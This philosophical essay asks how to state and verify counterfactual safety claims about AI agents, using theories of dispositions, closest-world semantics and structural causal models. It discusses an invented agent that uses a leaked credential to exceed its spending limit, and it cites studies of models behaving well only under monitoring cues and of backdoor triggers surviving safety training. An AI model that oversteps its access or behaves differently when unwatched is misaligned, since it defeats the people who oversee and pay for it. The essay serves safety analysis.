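# What an AI system would do: counterfactual claims, causal models, contracts and trust in the world model

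## What a claim about untried behaviour says

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen in a situation that has not occurred. People make such statements about bridges, medicines and one another, and now about AI agents, which are programs that work through a task over many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a company's accounts. A developer about to release an agent, or an official deciding whether to allow the release, would like to know that it "would not seize resources if given the chance", where resources include money, computing power and access to other systems. Most of the situations this claim covers have never occurred, and some are bad enough that nobody wants to create them as a test.

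Philosophers, causal modellers, engineers who prove programs correct and evaluators who test AI models all have ways to state or check claims about untried behaviour. Their methods differ a lot, partly because each such claim contains several smaller ones.

### The parts of the claim

The sentence names a triggering situation (the chance) and a response (an attempt to take something). If the attempt succeeds, the outcome is that the agent has more than it should. The speaker usually also means that a standing tendency in the agent links the situation to the response. Philosophers call this a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years is still fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states that nothing about an object's actual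 behaviour is ever necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. So an agent that has never misbehaved may still have the tendency.

Words like "fragile" don't specify what triggers the behaviour. Striking the glass surely counts, but it's unclear whether twisting or shaking it does. "Power-seeking" is vague in the same way. The phrase "if given the chance" adds a condition without specifying it. The chance could be an unlocked account, an unlocked account that nobody checks, or a colleague offering to ignore what the system does.

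The simplest analysis of dispositions, which Ryle, Goodman and Quine endorsed, is that a thing is disposed to do M when C happens if and only if it would do M if C happened. The analysis has known counterexamples, in which something changes the tendency just as the trigger arrives (a "fink") or blocks the trigger's effect (a "mask"). Still, it shows that anyone who asserts a disposition must give an account of the counterfactual.

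### A purchasing agent

An invented example helps to keep the parts separate. A company uses an AI agent to buy computing from a cloud provider. The agent runs the company's cloud account under a spending limit, which only a manager may change. One day an engineer leaves a manager's credential (an access key) in a folder that the agent can read, and with that key the agent could raise the limit itself. Five yes-or-no variables describe the day:

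- C: the credential is within the agent's reach.
- N: the agent notices it.
- A: the agent raises the limit.
- H: a human reviewer reverses the change.
- R: the agent ends the day with more computing than allowed.

The example is realistic. OpenAI (2026) reported that during evaluations, some of its models found and used publicly exposed credentials for accounts on outside services.

The five letters reveal an ambiguity even before a causal modeller attaches equations and probabilities to them. "If C, then not A" is about what the agent does, while "If C, then not R" is about the outcome. The agent might raise the limit and the reviewer might reverse it before the agent buys anything, so A is true and R is false. Or the agent might leave the credential alone while a helpful colleague raises the limit without permission, so A is false and R may well be true. Someone who cares only about the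 cloud bill can accept the reversed change, but it should worry someone who wants to know what the agent is like.

### Actions and outcomes

"If C, then not A" is, roughly, an action claim, meaning a claim about what the system outputs for given inputs. "If C, then not R" is an outcome claim, about what then happens in the world. The two have to be checked in different ways. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees. According to the paper, without a world model one can verify only how inputs relate to outputs, though people often want to verify how inputs relate to outcomes. The paper's world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. People must be able to use it to work out what would happen as a result of a given output, in enough detail to express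 the safety property. A checker can check for a limit-raising command by looking only at the output, but whether the company ends up with too much computing also depends on the provider's software, whether the key still works, and the reviewer.

The usual mathematics of agents keeps the two apart. In the version that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out, the agent has a policy π, the rule that takes its inputs to its actions. The input at step t is the history of observations and actions so far, h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_t), together with a task g, and the policy gives a probability for each possible next action:

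a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g)

The environment e has a state s_t that the agent may see only in part. It moves on, and produces observations, by rules of its own:

s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t, e),  o_t ~ p(· | s_t, e)

An action claim constrains π. An example is the claim that π gives the limit-raising command a probability near zero for every history in some set. An outcome claim constrains π and p together.

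Anyone with a copy of the program can evaluate π. They feed in a history, read the output, repeat the run in case the choice is partly random, and then try another history. The fragile glass that philosophers write about can't be tested this way, since it breaks only once. The world is more like the glass. Zhu notes that real environments may not offer accurate simulators or interactions that are easy to run and can be reset. For example, nobody can return the company to nine in the morning, with the key in the folder, to see whether the reviewer acts differently.

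An action claim about an explicit list of inputs doesn't require a world model, but it doesn't answer the official's question. "The chance" describes the world, and the program receives only text, such as a list of files or an error message. Somebody has to say which inputs a misplaced credential would produce, and whoever does so is relying on a world model, even if only in their head. The problem grows over a working day, because each observation after the first depends on how the environment responded to the agent's earlier steps. To find out what the agent does at step 40, a checker needs to know what the environment would have returned during the first 39.

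Tests have the same gap. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any empirical evaluation assumes that the test inputs are similar enough to those the system will meet in use. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested for power-seeking, with resource acquisition as one category, and recorded it in 1.82% of tasks. That figure covers only the opportunities for power-seeking that the test's designers thought to include.

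### The closest world

Suppose no credential was left lying around today, and we claim that if one had been, the agent would have left it alone. The truth values of the claim's two halves don't determine whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives two examples, "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz" and "If Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food." The first is false, given her critiques of consumerism, and the second is true, even though all the component sentences are false.

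Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from Frank Ramsey's suggestion that a person can evaluate a conditional by adding the if-part to their beliefs, adjusting the rest only as far as consistency requires, and checking whether the then-part holds. To get from belief to truth, Stalnaker replaces the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could be. "If P, then Q" is true in a world w, such as the actual one, exactly when Q is true in the world where P is true and which otherwise differs minimally from w. A selection function f picks out this second world, written f(P, w).

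Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, thought it implausible that there is always exactly one closest world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would both have been French or both Italian? Nothing need favour either, so the natural repair is to require Q at every closest P-world. Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest one. Take worlds where Lewis is over seven feet tall: for each there is another in which the excess is smaller. The final version therefore asks only for some degree of similarity within which there are P-worlds and Q holds at all of them. (If P is true in no accessible world at all, the conditional counts as true by default.)

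Ties between equally close worlds matter for safety claims because, for Lewis, to deny "if P, then it would be that Q" is to assert "if P, then it might be that not Q". Suppose the agent picks its actions partly at random, and raises the limit in some of the closest worlds where the credential is within reach but not in others. Then "would raise it" and "would not raise it" are both false, and "might raise it" is true. On a strict reading, even a one-in-a-million chance that the agent raises the limit can make "would not raise it" false, provided the worlds where it does so are as close as the rest. That is probably stricter than the official intends, which is a reason to bring in probabilities.

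We can't change the if-part of a counterfactual and hold everything else fixed, as Lewis explains in the essay reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. If Caesar had stayed on his own side of the Rubicon, perhaps his ambitions or the orders he gave in camp would have been different too, and the noise of the oars certainly would have been. A key in a folder also has a history. An engineer may have left it there by mistake, or the security team may have planted it as a trap, with a reviewer watching, and the two histories lead to different values of H. In a company where keys turn up in folders only as traps, "if C, then not R" may be true only because a reviewer is watching.

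Closeness is also not the same as overall resemblance. Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, although a world where a wire fails and nothing follows is much more like ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis answered in 1979 by ranking what makes a world close. Avoiding large breaches of natural law comes first, then maximizing the region of exact match in particular facts, then avoiding small breaches. Approximate match counts for little or nothing. For the purchasing agent, this means keeping history fixed until shortly before the key gets into the folder, then letting events run without inventing a lucky outage that keeps the bill normal. The ranking has exceptions. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people say you would have won, so they are holding fixed something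 that happened after the choice. Stalnaker and Lewis both accepted that context partly determines which worlds count as closest. That is harmless in conversation, but anyone offering a safety assurance ought to state what they are holding fixed.

Evidence can still support or undermine a counterfactual. Stalnaker gives the example of someone wondering what the boss would have said if asked for a raise yesterday. That person could watch the boss respond to someone else's request, or ask the secretary about the boss's mood. These facts are relevant because the imagined world contains the same boss with the same habits, but they aren't decisive.

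### Adding a condition

If all ravens are black, then all old ravens are black, but a true counterfactual can become false when you add a condition to its if-part. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if you struck it, but not if it had soaked in water overnight and you struck it. Lewis gives a longer chain: if I had shirked my duty, no harm would have ensued; if you had shirked yours too, harm would have ensued; and if a third person had then done far more than their duty, no harm would have ensued. All of these sentences can be true together. Logicians call the inference from the simpler counterfactual to the more demanding one "strengthening the antecedent", and the closest-world account explains why it fails. The closest worlds where the more demanding if-part is true can be further away than those where the simpler one is true, so the outcome can differ.

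A toy model with three worlds shows this for the purchasing agent. In the actual world, the agent has no credential. In the nearest world where it has one, reviews go on as usual and it leaves the limit alone. In a somewhat more distant world, it has access to the credential, reads in a message that nobody checks the account, and raises the limit. So "It would not raise the limit if given the chance" is true, but "It would not raise the limit if given the chance and told that nobody checks" is false. A developer could honestly assert the first claim, and a customer whose agent later raised the limit after such a message would feel cheated.

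This gap occurs in trained systems. The test models in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) behaved differently depending on a monitoring cue, and broke the rules in the unmonitored condition. On Lewis's account, though, a condition can be added safely if it already holds in some of the closest worlds, because the plain claim already covers those worlds. For example, if messages about missing reviewers are routine at the company, the plain claim already covers them.

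Some philosophers defend the inference. Ken Warmbrōd argues that a counterfactual covers all the worlds in a certain range and that mentioning a new possibility changes the range, so the two match sentences cover different ranges. Later versions of this view also fit the fact that the order of the sentences matters. Once a speaker has granted that harm would follow if both people shirked, it sounds wrong to add "if I had shirked, no harm would have ensued". Similarly, a developer who has just conceded the case of the message can't comfortably go back to the plain claim. The dispute changes little for the official, since both sides agree that accepting the first sentence in its original context doesn't justify accepting the second.

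### The checker's model and the agent's model

Being told that nobody checks is also different from nobody checking. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the point that telling human subjects no one is observing them is neither neutral nor equivalent to their actually being unobserved. The message to the purchasing agent is an input, but whether a reviewer will look at the account is a fact about the company, and the message may be false.

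The world model, in the sense used so far, is a formal description of the environment and the other agents in it, and it belongs to whoever checks the claim. The internal model is the picture of the world that the AI system itself acts on, or acts as if it had. The literature often uses "world model" for both. For example, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) mentions both the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues require for a guarantee and research on the board positions that a language model represents internally when it learns the game Othello. Zhu finds the term ambiguous even among people who build agents.

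Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about the internal kind. They consider a finite environment with unchanging rules, which the agent observes in full. If the agent can achieve every goal made of up to n successive sub-goals (n greater than 1), with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, then its policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and

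|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and watch which option it pursues, since its choice is evidence about which option is more likely to succeed. A competent agent must therefore have learned a good deal about its surroundings. The theorem does not guarantee that the checker's own description of those surroundings is any good.

What counts as wanting something depends partly on the agent's internal model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a later definition of Stalnaker's, on which desiring something means being disposed to do whatever would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that definition, the purchasing agent could exceed its limit without wanting to, if its internal model represented the key as one the manager had issued to it for that purpose. It could also want to exceed the limit but leave the key alone because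 its internal model represented the key as a trap.

Dalrymple and colleagues face the same choice with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If "harmful" means harmful in fact, the specification needs a very detailed world model. If it means advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, verification needs a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. A rule for the purchasing agent could likewise forbid ending the day over the limit, which requires a model of the provider and the reviewer, or forbid taking what the agent's internal model marks as off limits, which requires a way to read that model.

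## The view that the claim describes a standing property of the system

The philosophy of dispositions suggests a way to avoid the work of describing the cloud provider, the reviewer and everyone else who might access the account. A manufacturer can print "fragile" on a box of glasses without knowing who will buy them or what floor they might fall on. If "safe" works the same way, then "it would not seize resources if given the chance" describes the agent as it is now, and whatever makes the claim true is already inside the agent.

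### Why "safe" might work like "fragile"

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, traces a glass's fragility to its silicon bonds. When the glass warps, some bonds break and start a chain reaction. Philosophers call a property like this bonding the causal basis of a disposition such as fragility. They disagree about whether every disposition must have one, but an AI agent's weights are an obvious candidate. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the program turns inputs into outputs. They exist before anyone leaves a key in a folder, and engineers can copy them, store them and at least try to examine them.

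In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis assumes that exact internal duplicates have the same dispositions, as long as they are subject to the same laws of nature. Software can have such duplicates, since a developer may run the same weights for thousands of customers. If safety is a property of the weights, a developer who establishes it once has established it for every copy. Claims about outcomes are harder to transfer from one customer to another, because each customer has different reviewers and locks.

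An inspector couldn't just look for a single safety feature, though. McKitrick points out that crystal glasses and eggshells are both fragile though their structures differ, and that in metals the same structure underlies both electrical and thermal conductivity. Likewise, two agents might leave keys alone for different internal reasons, and whatever makes an agent search persistently for cheap computing might also make it use a key it finds.

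### Finks, masks and mimics

Lewis adds a time to the simple conditional analysis: x is disposed at t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t. For the purchasing agent, s is having a manager's key within reach and r is raising the spending limit.

C. B. Martin's counterexample is a machine called an electro-fink, which makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Before that, the wire is dead, yet it would conduct if a conductor touched it. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead the instant a conductor touches it, so the wire is live beforehand even though it wouldn't conduct if touched.

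Lewis argues that a fink doesn't have to act instantly, because many responses take time. If the response is enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone, then an ordinary circuit-breaker that trips partway through is a fink. This answers a possible objection that no real machine is fast enough to be a fink because the response would happen in the moment the disposition takes to vanish.

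Retraining on detection would work like the circuit-breaker. Suppose the company pauses its agent as soon as it opens the manager's key, and retrains it to leave keys alone before it can buy anything. The agent would then not end the day over its limit, even though, as it stands this morning, it has a tendency to go over. Lewis notes that in such cases the disposition to begin the process isn't finkish. The agent would still open the key, and that would appear in a log. In the opposite kind of fink, an agent that keeps learning while it works might have no tendency to misuse keys until it finds one, along with a record of how other agents used it to finish their work faster.

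A mask blocks a disposition's response without removing the disposition. The usual example is packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. An output filter can play a similar role for an agent. Suppose the filter deletes any command to change a spending limit before it reaches the cloud provider. The limit never changes, but the agent issues the command every time it obtains a key. Whether the filter is a mask depends on what counts as the response. It masks the tendency if the response is a raised limit, but not if the response is the command itself, since the agent still issues the command.

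With a mimic, the expected response comes about for another reason. Lewis's example is the Hater of Styrofoam, who hears someone strike a styrofoam dish and comes and tears it apart. The dish would break if you struck it, but it seems wrong to call it fragile. An agent whose good conduct depends on signs of a test is similar. It leaves the key alone because the folder looks like bait, much as the models in *Training Natural Schemers* responded to a monitoring cue. The parallel is imperfect because the agent's sensitivity to tests is internal, while the Hater is outside the dish. The agent therefore does have a disposition to behave well, but in a narrower range of circumstances than its developer hoped.

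Lewis suggests that calling something "fragile" implies that it would break in a standard way, and breaking through the Hater's intervention doesn't count. "Lethal" has no such requirement. We call HIV lethal even though it kills mostly by disabling the body's defences against other pathogens. "Dangerous" seems to work like "lethal". An agent that talks a colleague into raising the limit is dangerous even if it never touches the key. But the route matters when a developer uses "safe" to predict conduct in new settings, because good conduct that depends on signs of a test may stop when those signs are absent.

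Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, makes a similar point using Aristotle's distinction between the virtuous person, whose feelings and reason agree, and the merely continent person, who acts well against a contrary inclination. On a given day the two may act the same way. Zare argues that a model's outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them: the model may comply because it stably represents the relevant value, because it has picked up a habit tied to evaluation cues, or because it is being strategically deceptive. That seems right, and finks, masks and mimics can all create this ambiguity. The argument doesn't depend on Zare's more demanding claim that a system needs stakes of its own, a continuous history and an integrated self-model before it can have a character, since a glass has none of these and is still fragile.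 *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) cautions that many studies of AI "scheming" attribute to models beliefs and goals that the findings don't support.

Zare proposes an experiment that would go further than sampling outputs. Researchers would push a model's internal state away from its usual pattern, hold it there for a while, then release it and see whether it returns without the original prompt or reward cue. They would do the same to a control model that behaves identically under evaluation but learned that behavior in another way, such as by training on the evaluation cues. If both recover in the same way, the test does not distinguish them. Recovery also would not show that a disposition is good, since a bad one can be just as stable.

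### Lewis's repair

Martin concluded that dispositions are irreducible. Lewis thought this an overreaction and proposed a longer conditional instead. On this reformed analysis, x is disposed at t to give r in response to s if and only if there is a property B and a later time t′ such that:

- x has B at t, and B is intrinsic to x, meaning that any exact internal duplicate of x would have it too;
- if s happened to x at t and x kept B until t′, then s and B would together cause x to give r;
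- s and B would be a complete cause of r, as far as x's intrinsic properties are concerned.

An example shows why B is required to be intrinsic. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very big brother will make anyone who bothers him regret it. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, if only a filter keeps the company's spending under control, the restraint is a property of the filter, not of the system.

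The condition that x keeps B deals with finks. For the agent that the company would retrain, we ask what would happen if the key turned up and the old weights stayed in place long enough to finish the job. As with Stalnaker's match, adding a condition can change the answer. The agent would not overspend if the key turned up, but it would if the key turned up and it kept its old weights.

The word "cause" excludes properties that have nothing to do with the response, such as the glass's colour, and logical tricks, such as the property of either breaking or never having met a hammer. The cause must be complete because of a case that Lewis tentatively attributes to Martin. In that case, a glass has B but lacks a second property, B′. It needs both to break, and the blow itself would supply B′. B would then be part of the cause of the breaking, although the glass isn't fragile beforehand. Similarly,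 an agent's skill at changing spending limits isn't by itself a disposition to overspend if the agent has no inclination to change them until it learns something from finding the key.

Someone has to choose which parts of the agent to hold fixed in the claim that it would raise the limit if the key turned up. They can't all be held fixed, because an agent whose internal state never changed couldn't register the key. Lewis shows the same problem with the glass. If nothing inside the glass changed when a hammer hit it, it wouldn't bend, compress or vibrate, so it wouldn't break.

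The analysis implies that a single object can have opposite dispositions at the same time, which Lewis finds surprising but harmless. A glass might have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would remove the first before the glass could break. This is less harmless for a safety claim. If a developer shows that an agent is disposed to leave keys alone, the agent may still have a disposition to use them, and someone has to rule out that second disposition separately.

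The new conditional still gives the wrong answer when a disposition is masked. A glass in packing, for example, keeps its structure when you strike it but doesn't break. Lewis would write the exception into the stimulus, as when we define a poison as something that kills if you swallow it without its antidote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this conflicts with the premise that duplicates have the same dispositions. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is surely disposed to break when you strike it, so if the packed one isn't, their dispositions differ without any internal difference. Choi and Gundersen accept this sort of result and use it to defend the simple analysis against every counterexample. In their view, the packed glass is disposed only to break when you strike it without the packing. A developer who followed them could call an agent behind a filter safe,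 but couldn't conclude that a copy of the weights running without the filter is safe too.

### How many cases are enough

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that analyses of this kind face further problems even if they avoid finks and masks. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, recounts their example of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block breaks only if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle and force. It isn't fragile, even though a very precise conditional about breaking is true of it. Conversely, a crystal glass might survive one precise kind of drop and still be fragile. Also, one glass can be more fragile than another, but a conditional is either true or false.

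One proposal is that an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a specific way for C to come about, and context helps determine which proportion is suitable. The definition then needs no special clauses for finks and masks, because a fragile glass would still break in many cases where neither is present.

Vetter found a problem with objects that break only by chance. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop. Since it wouldn't definitely break in any of them, on a strict reading it breaks in none of the C-cases and isn't fragile. Vetter's remedy is to make each case a complete possible world, with the object and a stretch of time marked in it. The object then either breaks or doesn't in each case, and it breaks in 99% of them. Agents that choose their actions partly at random call for the same remedy.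 Otherwise an agent that raised the limit 99 times in 100 would count as having no disposition to raise it.

The concrete block also shows where the analogy between "safe" and "fragile" fails. A builder can ignore the block's one bad corner because nobody is likely to hit it by accident. But if a certain phrase makes an agent use any key it finds, people will look for that phrase, so the agent isn't safe. Zare cites experiments in which hidden triggers in policies survived several kinds of safety training.

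Small proportions add up even without an adversary. If an agent raises its limit on 0.2% of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 opportunities is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. Most people wouldn't describe that agent as disposed to raise its limit, but the company would still probably have to pay the bill. A safety claim therefore needs a much lower threshold than a claim about fragility. The theory doesn't set the threshold, so whoever makes the claim has to choose it.

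### Memory, tools and updates

The packing around a glass is clearly not part of the glass, but the boundary of an agent is a matter of choice. The purchasing agent consists of weights, written instructions, notes from earlier days, tools for reading folders and buying computing, and perhaps a filter. If "the system" means the weights, the filter is external to it, like the packing. If it means the whole product, the filter is one of its parts, and the restraint is a property of the product.

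Memory is the hardest part to classify. Suppose the agent's notes record that nobody has reviewed the account for a month. We could treat the notes as part of the circumstances and ask what the weights would do given notes of every kind, or we could treat them as part of the basis B. In the second case, the claim covers only an agent with these particular notes and may lapse when it writes new ones. Zare asks whether a retrieved memory merely adds text to the input or lastingly changes how the system evaluates things and acts, which seems a sensible way to decide between the two treatments. Zare also cites evidence that the relative order of the values language models express becomes less stable as conversations lengthen, so even fixed weights may not be enough to keep the claim true.

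Zare also writes an agent's action as

a_t = π_θ(x_t, ĉ_t)

where x_t is its internal state, ĉ_t is its own estimate of the context, and θ covers the learned parameters and anything that depends on memory. Two agents with identical dispositions can act differently because one of them has misread the situation. So a developer who has established how the agent acts on a given description of its surroundings still has to find out what description it would form.

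Tools raise the question of whether something can lose a disposition without itself changing. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key is disposed to open his front door but would lose that disposition if someone replaced the lock. One reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, and it keeps that. An agent can likewise keep its tendency to issue a certain command after the provider changes its software and the command stops working. It is more worrying when a new tool makes a harmless habit damaging.

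On both Lewis's analysis and the simple one, a system has a disposition at a particular time. After an update, evidence about the old weights therefore supports a claim about the new ones only if the update didn't change the properties that the disposition depends on.

### Whether safety is inside the system at all

McKitrick argues that some dispositions aren't intrinsic. Vulnerability seems to be a disposition, since a vulnerable thing is susceptible to harm even while nothing is harming it. But if you build a fortress around the thing, it stops being vulnerable without changing internally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such examples as hard to dismiss, though Park rejects McKitrick's case for extrinsic dispositions.

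An agent's being "dangerous to this company" seems to be the counterpart of the company's being vulnerable to the agent. If the cloud provider enforces a spending cap that no access key can change, the agent is no longer a danger to the company's bill, even though its weights haven't changed. Running an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, likewise protects everything outside the sandbox. An official might be satisfied with that protection, but the claim would then describe the agent and its surroundings together, and someone would have to check it again whenever the agent moved.

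Even philosophers who think dispositions are intrinsic disagree about whether an object can contain its own fink or mask. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) sets out the dispute between Choi and Randolph Clarke, who thinks it can. One of Clarke's examples is a strong man with an internal condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Another is from a childhood game of American football, when Clarke was running towards the goal and dropped the ball. He had the ability to score, but his tendency to drop the ball masked it. Choi replies that by this reasoning aluminium would be disposed to rust, because it has the kind of structure that makes metals rust and only its own oxide layer protects it, and healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky.

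Safety training could raise the same question about an AI system. Suppose early training taught a model to use whatever access it finds, and later training added a habit of refusing. Following Clarke, we could say that the model is disposed to take resources and that its refusals mask this disposition. Following Choi, we would say that it has no such disposition, because the refusals are part of the model. In practice it matters more whether someone can remove the refusals, and Zare cites work showing that researchers can manipulate a model's internal representation of refusal. Unlike aluminium, which grows a new skin when scratched, a model may not regain its refusals once they are removed.

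On Kittle's account, a phrase like "disposed to fall when unsupported" doesn't pick out a property until we specify the circumstances, and dispositions differ in how reliably the response must follow the trigger. A bird can be disposed to fly in ordinary air and to fall in a vacuum. It can have both dispositions in the same circumstances only if the required rates add up to no more than 100%. If it must fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, then falling can't require more than 10%. A boy playing youth football might count as disposed to score if he succeeds 30% of the time and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it 20% of the time, so he can have both dispositions. On this approach, a developer could say that a model is disposed to refuse in ordinary use and to take resources when a message contains a certain phrase, which is more useful to a customer than a verdict on whether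 the model is "really" power-seeking.

### How much of the world remains in the claim

Reading the claim as a description of the agent saves some work, because someone who knows the basis of a tendency can apply that knowledge to a new customer without starting again.

But the trigger and the response in the official's sentence are still part of the world. To decide whether an internal property is the basis of a disposition to take resources, a checker has to work out what that property would cause in a company with folders, keys and a cloud provider, just as a locksmith has to know about locks to say what a key can open.

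Manley and Wasserman's version requires even more. Its cases are specific situations, or whole worlds if Vetter is right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how hard it is to say how much each should count. A checker who lists the situations and weights them has already built a good part of a world model. Whether the agent has the disposition becomes a question about the agent alone only after the checker has done this.

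## The view that causal models can state the claim

A checker who lists the situations a claim covers and decides how much each should count has begun to build a world model without writing it down. Causal modellers describe the situation with explicit equations, change one and calculate what follows, so nobody has to judge which world is closest. The purchasing agent's five variables are most of what they need: C (the key is within reach), N (the agent notices it), A (it raises the limit), H (the reviewer reverses the change) and R (the agent ends the day with too much computing).

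### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model explains each endogenous variable with an equation that determines its value from its causes. It takes the exogenous variables, which are unobserved factors outside the model, as given. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, traces equations of this sort to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and takes the present framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A model consists of a signature, which lists the variables and the values each can take, and a function F_X for every endogenous variable X, which gives the value of X once all the other variables have values. A model is acyclic, or recursive, if its variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Given the values of the exogenous variables, the equations of an acyclic model have exactly one solution, which can be found by solving them in that order.

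The purchasing agent's day looks like this:

- C = U_C
- N = C and U_N
- A = N and U_A
- H = A and U_H
- R = A and not H

Each U is a yes-or-no factor. U_N stands for whatever decides whether the agent opens the right folder, U_A for whatever decides whether it uses a key it has noticed, and U_H for whatever decides whether the reviewer catches the change in time. Suppose that the factors are independent and that U_N, U_A and U_H are "yes" with probabilities 0.5, 0.02 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and the probability of U_C won't matter.)

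An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. So do(C = 1) deletes C = U_C and puts a key in the folder. The agent then raises the limit if it notices the key and is inclined to use it:

P(A | do(C = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

It ends the day with too much computing only if the reviewer also misses the change:

P(R | do(C = 1)) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

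The model now gives the action and the outcome separate probabilities, 0.01 and 0.001. If the company sacked the reviewer, written do(H = 0), the probability of the outcome would rise to 0.01 and that of the action would stay the same. The model also avoids the problem that a one-in-a-million chance can make "would not" false. Given the values of all the factors, the agent either would raise the limit or wouldn't, and 0.01 is the total probability of the cases in which it would.

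Finding a key in the records is different from putting one in the folder. In the company where keys appear only as traps, with a reviewer watching, the records would contain no case of overspending after a key appeared. But do(C = 1) puts a key there without the security team, and a reviewer who hasn't been warned still misses one change in ten. A company worried about careless engineers needs to know what happens under the intervention.

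This follows from the rule that an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it. Lewis's ranking similarly kept history fixed until shortly before the key appeared, but it relied on judgements about similarity. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes a statement that, for causal modellers, counterfactuals rest directly on the mechanisms that produce the hypothetical worlds. People sometimes reason upstream, as in "if there had been a key, the security team would have put it there". Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, count the exclusion of such "backtracking" as a limitation, because people use it when they judge causes. For a safety claim the exclusion mostly helps, because a backtracking answer would credit the agent with the vigilance of whoever set the trap.

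### Tomorrow and last Tuesday

The two probabilities above are for a new day, before anyone has observed anything. An investigator may instead ask about a past day. Suppose that last Tuesday a key was in the folder, the agent did not raise the limit, and nobody logged whether the agent noticed the key. The investigator may ask whether the agent would have raised the limit if it had noticed the key.

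The calculation has three steps:

1. Update the unobserved factors on what was seen. With a key in reach, a quiet day rules out only the case in which U_N and U_A are both "yes", which had probability 0.01. The cases that remain have probability 0.99 in total. In one of them, with probability 0.01, the agent was inclined to use a key but didn't notice this one.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for N with N = 1, and keep the updated factors.
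3. Compute. The agent now raises the limit exactly when U_A is "yes", so the probability is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.0101.

The figure was 0.02 before anyone looked at Tuesday's records. It roughly halves once they show a quiet day, because that is some evidence that the agent wasn't inclined to use the key. If a more detailed log showed that the agent had read the key and moved on, the figure would be zero. If the log showed that the agent never opened the folder, the figure would return to 0.02, because Tuesday would not have tested the agent's inclination.

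*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) also describes a way to draw this calculation. A "twin model" contains two copies of the equations, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. The copies share their unobserved factors, so the second describes Tuesday rather than some other day on which the agent noticed a key.

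An official deciding on a release needs to know about days other than Tuesday. If the factors take fresh values every day and the 0.02 is right, then the chance that the agent uses a key it notices tomorrow is 0.02, whatever happened on Tuesday. Quoting Tuesday's figure would understate the risk by about half. But if U_A is a feature of the weights that has the same value every day, and the 0.02 expresses the modeller's uncertainty about that value, then Tuesday's evidence carries over and 0.0101 is the right figure for tomorrow too. People who treat safety as a standing property of the system have something like this second model in mind. The five equations look the same in both models, so a developer who offers them should also say which factors persist. How anyone could learn that from the agent's behaviour is a separate problem.

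### Rules for reasoning with interventions

Two people who accept the same equations and probabilities will agree on these answers unless one of them has made a mistake. But people often lack a full model and want to know what follows from the few counterfactuals they agree on. David Galles and Pearl introduced three axioms for this purpose. In the notation used here, Y_x(u) is the value that Y would have if X were set to x, when the factors have the values u.

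- Effectiveness: X_x(u) = x. If someone sets a variable to a value, it has that value.
- Composition: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If setting W to w produces y, and setting Y to y produces w, then Y would have been y without either setting.

Reversibility excludes the multiple solutions that feedback can cause, as *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) explains. In acyclic models it adds nothing, because it follows from composition. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that Pearl has informally presented composition and effectiveness as the whole system for acyclic models, though the original system also needs axioms that give each variable exactly one value,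 plus the ordinary rules of logic. Halpern added an axiom that forbids loops of influence and proved the resulting system sound and complete for acyclic models, meaning that it proves exactly those formulas of the language that are true in all such models.

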